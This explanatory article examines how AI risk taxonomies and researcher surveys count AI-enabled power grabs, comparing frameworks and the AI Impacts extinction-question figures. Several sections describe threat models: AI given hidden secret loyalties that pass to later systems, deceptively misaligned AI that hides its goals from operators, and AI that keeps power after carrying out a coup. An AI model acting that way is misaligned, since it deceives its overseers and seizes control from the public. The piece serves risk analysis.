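# How AI risk estimates and surveys count takeovers by AI acting for humans

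## What is a takeover by AI acting for humans, and why is it hard to classify?

In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group seizes illegitimate control using AI that does what they want. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems take control for purposes that no human directing them intended. Writers on AI risk use "AI takeover" more loosely, sometimes for misaligned takeover alone and sometimes for any takeover that AI systems carry out, whether humans or AI systems end up in control. Researchers publish estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in surveys, forecasting tournaments and essays, but it is often hard to tell whether an estimate includes power grabs by humans.

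Part of the trouble is that such a power grab cuts across categories that researchers normally keep apart.

### The basic categories

Misuse is harm people cause by deliberately using AI for harmful ends, as when a criminal has an AI system break into a hospital's computers. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives nearly the same definition, describing a misaligned AI as one that "doesn't reliably pursue the goals that its users or makers want it to". The "or" in both definitions leaves unclear whose goals count when users and makers want different things.

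Power concentration means that control over society passes to very few people, suddenly or gradually. 80,000 Hours uses the term only for the extreme case in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A power grab over one government would not meet that definition, since no government today makes all those decisions. Power can also concentrate without a power grab. For example, governments funded mainly by taxes on AI companies may stop needing their citizens' work or goodwill, or one company may outgrow the rest of the world economy.

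Disempowerment is a lasting loss of control over the future, but sources differ on who has to lose control. The 80,000 Hours profile uses the phrase "political disempowerment of almost all humans", which can include a takeover that leaves a human ruler in power. A definition that requires *all* humans to lose control excludes every successful power grab by humans, because at least one human is still in charge.

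Existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though some sources use a narrower definition. Extinction is easy to classify, but people disagree about whether a power grab would count as the second kind of catastrophe. For example, a dictator might rule forever while everyone else lives comfortably but has no say in anything. 80,000 Hours grants that people under such a regime could be better off materially than today's richest, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents. It still counts the narrowing of values and the risk of irreversible moral mistakes as serious losses. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about that world could still classify it differently.

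### How a small group could seize power

Seizing a state has always required help from many people, who can refuse to give it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work without AI. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making everyone believe they have already won. They take the radio station, announce victory, occupy a few important buildings and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest never find out what their comrades think. An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another, as happened in Venezuela.

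In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI would remove that need. They mean systems that outperform top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Both were far beyond what existed when they published in April 2025. Their threat model has three risk factors.

One is an AI workforce with a *singular loyalty* to an institutional leader, which can be set up openly. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to want military robots that follow presidential orders. Davidson told Filan that programming them this way might be completely legal under current US law. Robots that refuse unlawful orders are also difficult for engineers, because the robots would have to judge what is lawful, perhaps during a constitutional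 crisis, and commanders may not trust them to do so. In the civil service, obedient AI would replace officials who can now delay, refuse orders or talk to the press.

Another is the *secret loyalty*. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 post, defines a model as having one when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor is called the principal, a term also used for any person or group an AI system acts for. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company. In their scenario, the executive replaces human staff with openly obedient AI, then orders it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until one is designing or running weapons for the army.

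The remaining factor is *exclusive access* to powerful capabilities. Davidson and colleagues roughly calculate how large an AI workforce one company could have. They divide the estimated 10²³ computing operations per second that the largest AI company could have by 2030 by estimates for a human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion people. A few executives or officials who alone could use such a workforce to hack or design weapons might break into the state's automated weapons. If the state had none, they might secretly build their own. The 2026 forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* adds a route that doesn't require exclusive access, in which a smaller coalition can cause well-timed disruption as hacking ability on the level of Anthropic's Mythos model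 spreads.

The factors reinforce one another. In a fictional scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the head of a US government AI project replaces its researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has that AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. He waits while the army deploys drones and tanks with the same hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

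Davidson still sees obstacles for a company head, who has much more to hide than a president who centralises power openly. He told Filan that somebody might test a stored copy of the model years later and discover the loyalty. Armies also run hundreds of different systems, which contractors review and security officers already check for foreign sabotage.

### The parallel with misaligned takeover

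Davidson compares the two kinds of takeover in a three-step outline, reproduced in a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration*. Both start when humanity develops superhuman AI. In one version, a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizes power for itself, while in the other, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. The AI can use exactly the same hacking, drones and persuasion in both. A survey respondent who reads about AI systems "taking control" could picture either one.

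Davidson and colleagues argue that people could use AI to take over whether or not developers solve alignment. If developers can align AI to a chosen goal, they can align it to one person as easily as to the public good. If they fail without noticing, somebody might stage a coup using deceptively misaligned AI, which only pretends to share its operators' aims. Such a coup might work for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

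Filan also argued that a secretly loyal AI and a deceptively misaligned one are "basically just the same thing", because both hide their real goals from the people around them. A company that managed to build a secretly loyal AI should therefore worry that it had built a deceptively misaligned one. Davidson replied that the ability to deceive is different from the inclination to do so, and that a company's own tests might give it good evidence about the inclination. He added that when an AI's makers coach it to pass particular tests, its passing them doesn't show that it could fool tests it has never seen. He expects secret loyalties to become feasible earlier than unprompted scheming, because a huge research effort can work out the deception in advance and train it into the AI.

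Davidson's argument is stronger as a point about engineering, but Filan's observation is a bigger problem for anyone classifying the event afterwards. Both kinds of AI lie to their operators, wait and then strike. They differ in whether a person gave them their goal on purpose, and an outsider may have no way of finding that out. Davidson and colleagues recommend the same remedy one would want against misalignment, an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives of any kind.

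### Four test cases

Four fixed cases make it possible to check what a given question or estimate includes.

In the ruler case, a head of government uses obedient AI to seize permanent power, and few people die. "Permanent" here means lasting beyond the ruler's death. Davidson and colleagues think AI systems could go on preserving and pursuing a coup leader's goals far into the future.

In the developer case, the outcome is the same, but the plotter is the head of an AI company, who seizes permanent power using AI secretly loyal to them. The army or ministry that deployed it believes that the AI serves the state.

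The runaway case also begins with someone ordering an AI to seize power, but the AI keeps the power after seizing it.

The mass-death case is the same as the ruler case, except that the ruler has a large share of humanity killed. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader who no longer needs human supporters could commit atrocities. 80,000 Hours cites the precedent of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

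None of the cases specifies how much territory is taken over. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about control of a single country, though Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the country leading in AI could lead to control of the rest of the world. A question about the fate of humanity as a whole would cover the global version of the ruler case but might well not cover the national one.

There are at least four ways to sort these cases, and they give different answers.

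| Case | Who gave the order? | Did the AI obey? | Who ends up in control? | How many die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Head of government | Yes | The ruler | Few |
| Developer | Company head | Yes to the company head, no to the institution using it | The company head | Few |
| Runaway | Some person or group | At first, then no | The AI | Left open |
| Mass-death | Head of government | Yes | The ruler | A large share of humanity |

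If we classify them by who gave the order, all four cases are misuse, because in each a human wanted power seized and told an AI to do it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seems to sort risks this way. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI* reported that he lists "misuse for seizing power" separately from "autonomy risks". This test is not always clear-cut, because misuse requires harmful ends, and Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter might sincerely believe that seizing power is the only way to prevent a global catastrophe.

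Sorting the cases by whether the AI obeys gives a different result. The ruler and mass-death cases involve no misalignment, because the AI does exactly what the person in charge wants. The runaway case now counts as misalignment. The developer case is hard to classify because the AI obeys the head of the company that made it but betrays the army that deployed it. If misalignment means departing from what "developers or users" intended, either answer is defensible, and a survey that uses this wording without explaining it will probably get both.

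Sorting by who ends up in control separates the runaway case from the other three, but it requires choosing a date at which to judge who is in control. If an AI lets the coup leader govern for a year before pushing the leader aside, the runaway case looks just like the ruler case for that year. The two may look alike for longer if a human figurehead is useful to the AI.

The ruler case and the mass-death case differ only in the number of deaths. A definition of catastrophe that requires mass death excludes the ruler and developer cases, even if the new regime is permanent. A definition that requires extinction excludes all three, because the ruler and many of the ruler's subjects survive even in the mass-death case.

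### Some vocabulary for the numbers

Three ideas from probability and statistics come up whenever somebody puts figures on these cases. All the numbers below are invented.

The probabilities of different categories can safely be added only if the categories are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no event can belong to more than one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives misuse a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment an 8% chance, and both figures include the same 2 percentage points for the runaway case. The chance of a catastrophe from either source is then 6 + 8 − 2 = 12%, not the 14% that simple addition would give. Mutually exclusive categories may still not cover every event, so many lists end with an "other" option.

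A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another happens. It is written P(A | B), read as "A given B", and equals P(A and B) / P(B). For example, a forecaster might put the chance that AI surpasses top human experts by 2040 at 50%, and the chance of a power grab *if* that happens at 10%. The unconditional chance of both is then 0.50 × 0.10 = 5%. The 10% is not directly comparable with another forecaster's unconditional figure.

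The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. Survey researchers like it because a few extreme answers barely change it. But when a survey splits a risk into parts, the medians of the parts may not add up to the median of the whole. For example, three respondents might give misaligned takeover 1%, 10% and 2%, and power grabs 10%, 1% and 2%, in the same order. The median for each risk is 2%, and the two medians add up to 4%. If the risks are treated as mutually exclusive, though, the respondents' totals are 11%, 11% and 4%, so the median total is 11%.

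## Where do standard lists of AI risks put a power grab?

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of taxonomies, or organised lists, of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected these lists in *The AI Risk Repository*, and by March 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They found that people used the same word for different problems, and that some problems went by several names.

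Four influential taxonomies disagree about where a power grab belongs, largely because they disagree about whose intentions matter: the user's, the developer's or society's.

### Power grabs as malicious use

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, places power grabs most clearly. It lists four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Concentration of power has its own section under malicious use, in which "individuals or groups intentionally use AIs to cause harm", alongside bioterrorism, persuasive AI and the release of uncontrolled AI agents. The paper calls concentration of power "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens.

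This definition depends only on the user's intent, not on who built the AI or whether they approved, so it covers both the ruler case and the developer case. Hendrycks and colleagues name both governments and corporations as possible culprits. They also count a permanent dystopian society as an existential catastrophe and, like Davidson and colleagues, think AI could keep a regime going after the dictator's death.

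A power grab does not fit perfectly under malicious use. The paper's introduction summarises that category as "malicious actors using AIs to cause large-scale devastation", which describes mass death much better than a bloodless coup. Somebody who read only that line might well leave out power grabs. The word "malicious" is awkward too. In the paper's route to totalitarianism, governments respond to the threat of terrorism with intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, which could begin as an honest overreaction.

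The runaway case belongs in two of the paper's categories, malicious use and rogue AI. Malicious use includes people deliberately building dangerous agents. One example is ChaosGPT, a GPT-4-based agent whose makers instructed it in 2023 to "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance". It looked up nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but got no further. If a much more capable agent obeyed such an order and then stopped answering to the person who gave it, it would also be a rogue AI, the category for systems that humans can't control.

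### Against whose wishes?

In Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers at Google DeepMind describe how a company might prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. They consider four areas of risk:

- Misuse, when a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer".
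- Misalignment, when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm, also "against the intent of the developer".
- Mistakes, when the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks, which are "harms that no human or AI intends" and which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems.

The definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended. They make sense for a company planning how to protect its own products, and they cover a head of government who breaks a company's rules by turning its model against the legislature. They work less well if the company openly built military robots to follow the president's orders, which Davidson thinks might be legal. If the president then used the robots in a coup, it would be hard to say whether this went against the company's intent or was something the contract never mentioned.

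The developer case is the most deliberate power grab of the four test cases, yet it may fall outside all four areas. If "the developer" means the head of the company, the coup isn't misuse or misalignment, because it is exactly what the developer wants. It isn't a mistake, because the AI knows what it is doing. Nor is it a structural risk, because somebody intended it, and Shah and colleagues exclude from that area any harm that changing one person's behaviour would have prevented.

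The answer changes if "the developer" means the company as an institution, including the board, safety staff and engineers who knew nothing about the plot. In that case, the company head is a user acting against the developer's wishes and the AI is knowingly helping, so the case counts as both misuse and misalignment. The paper's longer definition of misalignment doesn't settle the matter. It refers to harm that an AI causes for reasons "that the system designers would not endorse", but in the scenario from Davidson and colleagues, AI systems loyal to the company head do much of the designing, and they would endorse those reasons.

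Shah and colleagues warn that their areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. They also say their idea of misuse is similar to a 2018 definition of malicious use by Brundage and colleagues, which covers anyone who deploys AI "with an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organization or collective". That definition doesn't mention the developer's wishes, so it easily covers the developer case.

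Dictatorship appears in two places in the DeepMind paper. Under misuse, Shah and colleagues warn that AI may "concentrate power in the hands of individuals who control it". Under structural risks, they list the "stability of dictatorship lock-in". Structural risks are harms that nobody intends, so this placement seems odd, since dictators generally intend to stay in power. Perhaps seizing power counts as misuse, while the social conditions that sustain the regime are structural. This distinction matters because the paper sets out defences against misuse and misalignment but leaves structural risks out of scope.

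### Two classifications in one repository

Slattery and colleagues sort every risk twice, by cause and by kind of harm. Their Causal Taxonomy records which entity caused the risk (human, AI or other), whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy divides the harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A risk has exactly one value for each causal factor but can belong to several domains.

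The causal questions are easy to answer for the ruler case, in which a human intentionally causes the harm after the AI is deployed. Surprisingly, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside lower-quality jobs and the carbon footprint of data centres, rather than of malicious actors and misuse. The description refers to power and resources concentrating in groups with access to powerful AI, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". A reader could easily take this to mean very rich technology companies rather than a coup, which matters because an MIT study has since asked experts to estimate likelihoods for the repository's categories.

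Many of the methods a plotter would use appear under malicious actors. One subdomain covers surveillance and propaganda "with the aim of manipulating political processes", and another covers cyberattacks and weapons. The means of a coup can therefore fall in one domain of the repository and its result in another. The mass-death case fits the weapons subdomain directly, because that subdomain includes using weapons to cause mass harm. The killings therefore place it under an additional, more alarming heading, even though the ruler's motive and method of taking power may be the same in both cases.

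The developer case might also be classified as misalignment. The subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals covers conflicts with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users", and its description says that humans may introduce the behaviour during development. Its examples are accidents of training, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended shortcut to a high score. But an army that deploys a secretly loyal AI is a user, and the AI acts against the army's goals.

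The runaway case is hard to classify even by cause. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", without specifying whose goal. The AI may have expected to keep the power, but the person who gave the order certainly didn't. The entity could be the human who started the takeover or the AI that finished it. The "other" option, used for 21% of the coded risks, exists partly for such interactions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification. They haven't formally tested whether independent users of the repository would sort new risks the same way, and power grabs would make a good test.

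### Outside anyone's control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. None of the eight sections in its chapter on risks is devoted to power concentration. The sections on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

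A plotter could use nearly all of those as tools for a takeover, but none of them is itself a takeover. *2026 international safety report*, a summary by the security professionals' association ASIS, says misuse means that someone "intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes". By that definition, every test case would count as misuse, regardless of what the developer wanted.

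Loss of control is one of the two malfunctions, and it means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control". This definition excludes the ruler and developer cases, because a person still controls the AI, but it includes the runaway case once the AI stops obeying. The experts say that somebody might deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control. The resulting loss of control would still come under "malfunctions", even though the AI might be working exactly as its maker intended.

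The same report defines misalignment more broadly than the other three taxonomies. A misaligned AI tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities "or society as a whole", depending on the context. A military robot that helps a president abolish elections is therefore aligned if the president's intentions count and misaligned if society's do. If the developer's intentions count, the answer depends on what the developer intended. But even on the broadest reading, this case isn't a loss of control, because the president is still giving the orders.

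### Sorting by pace

One way to avoid arguing about intentions would be to ask how a catastrophe unfolds. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks from *accumulative* ones. Decisive risks are abrupt, large-scale events that end in extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Accumulative risks are smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 already weakened by manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and rights abuses. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents, markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

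If pace is the only test, the ruler case could be either a decisive or an accumulative risk. It would be decisive if a president's robots surrounded the legislature overnight, and accumulative if the president spent ten years filling the courts with loyalists, though the president might end up with the same powers either way.

Kasirzadeh's two paths differ in more than pace. The decisive path begins with the creation of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and a coup carried out by obedient AI doesn't have that cause. The accumulative path ends with institutions breaking down, whereas a permanent dictatorship's institutions work so well that nobody can remove it. Surveillance and lost rights could be stages on the way to either outcome, so Kasirzadeh's account helps explain how a slow power grab might begin, but it is less useful for classifying one that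 has succeeded.

### What sorting by cause is good for

Applying each scheme's wording to the four cases gives roughly the following results.

| Scheme | Ruler | Developer | Runaway | Mass-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use and rogue AIs | Malicious use |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, if the developer objects | No area if the company head is "the developer"; misuse and misalignment if the company is | Misuse and misalignment, if the developer objects to both | Misuse, if the developer objects |
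| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | Unclear, perhaps "other" | Human, intentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Socioeconomic harm | Socioeconomic harm, perhaps also AI system safety | AI system safety | Socioeconomic harm and malicious actors |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No section of its own | No section of its own | Loss of control | Malicious use, if the weapons are biological, chemical or digital |
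| Kasirzadeh | Neither type fits well | Neither type fits well | Decisive, if the AI is superintelligent | Possibly decisive in its effects, but not in its cause |

The best argument for sorting risks by cause is that knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. Shah and colleagues chose their areas for this reason. To stop hostile users, they would secure the model against theft, vet the people who get access and monitor their requests. To guard against a hostile AI, they would improve its training and treat it like an employee who might be a spy. A list based only on outcomes would group the ruler case with the runaway case, because most people lose their say in both, and would hide that the two need different defences.

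Better alignment might have prevented the runaway case, but it could make the ruler's AI more dependable. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they particularly emphasize good governance. A funder who mistook the risk of power grabs for a misalignment risk could fund the wrong research.

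However, risks with the same cause can need remedies that partly conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues count both terrorism and abuse by governments and corporations as malicious use, but they note that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce terrorism while making that abuse worse. The usual defence against misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, which assumes that the people guarding those capabilities are not bad actors themselves. Shah and colleagues do recommend limiting how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on their own authority. That would constrain most insiders, but not a company head who could override the limit.

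Mixed cases have several causes at once. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and they suggest using the defences for both misuse and misalignment. This is sensible for a company choosing defences, and listing the same danger twice does little harm. But a forecaster who gives each category a probability and adds them up will overestimate the total risk if the same case is counted in both.

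## What do large surveys of AI researchers ask, and does it cover power grabs?

Respondents to the best-known survey of AI researchers give one probability for a very bad outcome, whatever kind of AI disaster causes it. Because the survey doesn't divide the danger into categories, it doesn't count the same case twice. Whether the answers include power grabs depends largely on how respondents read the phrase "disempowerment of the human species".

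AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The figures people usually quote come from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released them in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025.

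The 2024 results have been slow to appear. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In March 2026, the creator of the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) was still waiting for them.

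AI researchers' views on the pace of development may have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of those asked said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the results don't show a clean trend, and neither result is an estimate of how likely any outcome is.

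For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 15% responded. The invitation offered $50 for taking part and described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, so that it wouldn't especially attract people who worry about AI risk. Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the researchers test whether a question's wording affected the answers.

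### The three extinction questions

Near the end of the survey, respondents saw one of three questions about extinction. Each began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and then described the same outcome: "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

- The general question gave the cause as "future AI advances".
- The loss-of-control question gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
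- The 100-year question repeated the general question and added "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists this version as new that year.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

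The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. (In one place the journal article describes the last column as the share who answered *more* than 10%. That can't be right for the loss-of-control question, because if 51% had gone above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.)

### Why did the narrower question get the higher answer?

The loss-of-control question covers only part of what the general question covers, because any catastrophe that results from humans being unable to control advanced AI also results from future AI advances. A consistent person therefore couldn't give the loss-of-control question a higher probability, yet its median was 10%, twice the general question's 5%. The medians were the same in 2022, though fewer than 170 people answered each question that year.

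Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. The doubling also looks more dramatic than it is, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few choose one between 5% and 10%. Suppose 47 of 100 respondents say 10% or more, and the next ten highest answers are all 5%. The median is then 5%, but if four of those ten people had said 10% instead, it would be 10%.

The means don't jump in this way, but they differ in the same odd direction. The gap between 16.2% and 19.4% is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that random assignment alone would produce. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the wording probably made some difference.

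Perhaps naming a specific cause made catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have mistakenly given the chance of catastrophe *if* humans can't control AI, which would be higher. Grace and colleagues found a much larger inconsistency elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2116. The two ideas are nearly the same, and the researchers say they don't know what explains the gap.

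### Why can't one figure be subtracted from the other?

Subtracting the loss-of-control figure from the general figure does not give the risk of misuse, or of power grabs specifically. The subtraction assumes that the general question measures all AI catastrophes and the loss-of-control question measures misaligned takeovers. But it gives 5 − 10 = −5 percentage points with the medians and 16.2 − 19.4 = −3.2 with the means, and a probability can't be negative.

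Even if the answers had come out in the expected order, subtracting one median from the other wouldn't show how much risk people assign to other causes. Suppose three people give consistent answers: 5%, 5% and 30% to the general question, and 1%, 5% and 10% to the loss-of-control question. Both medians are 5%, so subtraction leaves 0% for other causes. But individually, the three people left 4%, 0% and 20%, which has a median of 4% and a mean of 8%.

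Subtracting one mean from the other is more reliable. In this example the difference between the two means is also 8%, and random assignment makes it reasonable to compare the means of two separate groups. But a positive difference would include both the risk of power grabs and every other way that AI could ruin humanity without anyone losing control of it, such as a terrorist using obedient AI to design a pandemic.

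Some power grabs might also be missing from the remainder, because "human inability to control" doesn't specify which humans. In the developer case, the company head controls the AI, but the army that deployed it and the government that paid for it do not. A respondent who pictured a secretly loyal army could reasonably count it as a failure of human control, and the subtraction would then remove a power grab that it was supposed to isolate.

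### Does rule by one human disempower the species?

All three questions are about the same outcome, so any power grab has to fit the same wording. In the ruler case on a world scale, few people die, so it counts only if it is a "disempowerment of the human species" about as permanent and severe as extinction.

A literal reader might exclude such a takeover because one human is still in charge. The word "similarly" also sets a high bar, since a respondent may well consider billions of people living comfortably without a vote a much better outcome than billions of deaths.

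But we normally say that a dictator has disempowered a nation even if the dictator was born there. On that reading, the human species is disempowered if one person decides everything, even though that person keeps power. The survey's wording doesn't settle which reading is right, because it has no qualifier like the "almost all humans" in the 80,000 Hours profile.

The reason for the wording favours the stricter reading, though not decisively. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace explains that the researchers asked about more than extinction because they were interested in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people survive. A dictatorship in which people go on living, working and raising children doesn't obviously fit that description, but someone who thinks humanity's value lies mostly in its future potential might disagree.

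The answer could also change over time. While the ruler lives, one human is in control. But Davidson and colleagues think the AI might keep enforcing the ruler's orders after the ruler dies. If it does, there may be no living human who can change anything, and even someone who reads the question literally would have to say that humanity has been disempowered. The answer could therefore become a clear "yes" decades after the coup, even if the AI never disobeys.

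The word "causing" is a smaller problem. Advances in AI make the ruler's coup possible, but a respondent might say that the ruler caused it. The assessments of the four cases below assume that each power grab covers the whole world, since a coup in one country probably wouldn't count.

| Case | General question | Loss-of-control question |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Depends on whether one human in charge is enough to save the species from "disempowerment" | Probably not, because the ruler controls the AI |
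| Developer | Same as the ruler case | Unclear, because the company head controls the AI but the institutions using it don't |
| Runaway | Yes, if the AI keeps power permanently | Yes, if the AI keeps power permanently |
| Mass-death | More likely than the ruler case, though people survive | Probably not, because the ruler controls the AI |

The 5% median for the general question may therefore include a lot of risk from power grabs, or almost none. Treating all of it as misalignment risk would be absorption, but we can't tell from the published answers how much power-grab risk it includes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) has the same ambiguity because it adapted the general question for an audience at Harvard University, whose average estimate before the event was 50.5%. That audience was largely self-selected, and the researchers made other changes too,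 so we can learn little from the gap between 50.5% and 16.2% about how anyone read "disempowerment".

Every respondent in 2023 also answered a broader question, in which a power grab could be counted differently. They assumed that AI would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, while "on balance bad" got a median of 15% and a mean of 18%.

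The five options are mutually exclusive, so respondents could not count a dictatorship twice. But someone who expects a permanent dictatorship with decent living standards might put it under "on balance bad". The figure that people quote as the risk of catastrophe would then exclude the probability they gave it.

Grace and colleagues note that the medians for "extremely bad" and for the extinction questions are close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined were extinction or similar disempowerment. The similar medians are weak evidence for this, because dividing 100% among five options seems to have lowered the "extremely bad" answers. Their mean was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question, even though "extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and respondents could take highly capable AI for granted when estimating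 it.

### Concern about authoritarian rulers

One part of the survey covered a danger close to a power grab. A random half of the respondents, 1,345 people, rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 73% said it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses also got 73%, and the spread of false information had the highest share, at 86%.

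Grace and colleagues also ranked the scenarios by how many researchers chose "extreme" concern. By this measure, researchers worried more about rulers using AI than about AI with the wrong goals. Authoritarian rulers came third. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set badly came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing humans' role in decisions came tenth.

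The 73% is a share of respondents, each of whom was rating a mixture of how likely the scenario is and how bad it would be. It therefore doesn't show that they think a power grab is more likely than a misaligned takeover. One respondent might tick "extreme concern" because they are 90% sure that several governments will use AI for censorship, which they consider bad but reversible. Another might tick it because they see a 1% chance of a permanent world dictatorship and can't imagine much worse. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate likelihood from severity.

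The scenario also differs from the ruler case because it concerns people who already rule and want to control their subjects. An existing police state with better cameras would fit, even if nobody had seized power. The developer case fits only after the company head has taken power. The figure is therefore good evidence that AI researchers take the political uses of AI seriously, but it can't be converted into a share of the 5%.

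### Letting researchers answer in their own words

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question. Respondents wrote their own answers and were given no scenario, so the question's wording couldn't steer them towards extinction or dictatorship.

However, open answers measure what comes to mind first. A researcher who thinks there is a 3% chance of an AI-enabled coup might still write about job losses, because those seem nearly certain. Someone then has to sort the answers into categories, which brings back the problems of taxonomies. The result is a count of mentions, not a probability.

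AI Impacts points out that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a low response rate does matter for estimating what share of all AI researchers worry about something.

The 2023 survey also let respondents answer in their own words. In the list of scenarios, 115 people added an "other" danger, and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. Grace noticed that several people mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, which she takes as some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probabilities they gave.

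### The dispute over framing

Newspaper headlines mostly left out these distinctions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics complain that the survey exaggerates the risk. In one version of this complaint, which Grace describes in the *FAQ*, the survey focuses so much on existential risk that unworried researchers quit in disapproval, leaving the worried ones to answer.

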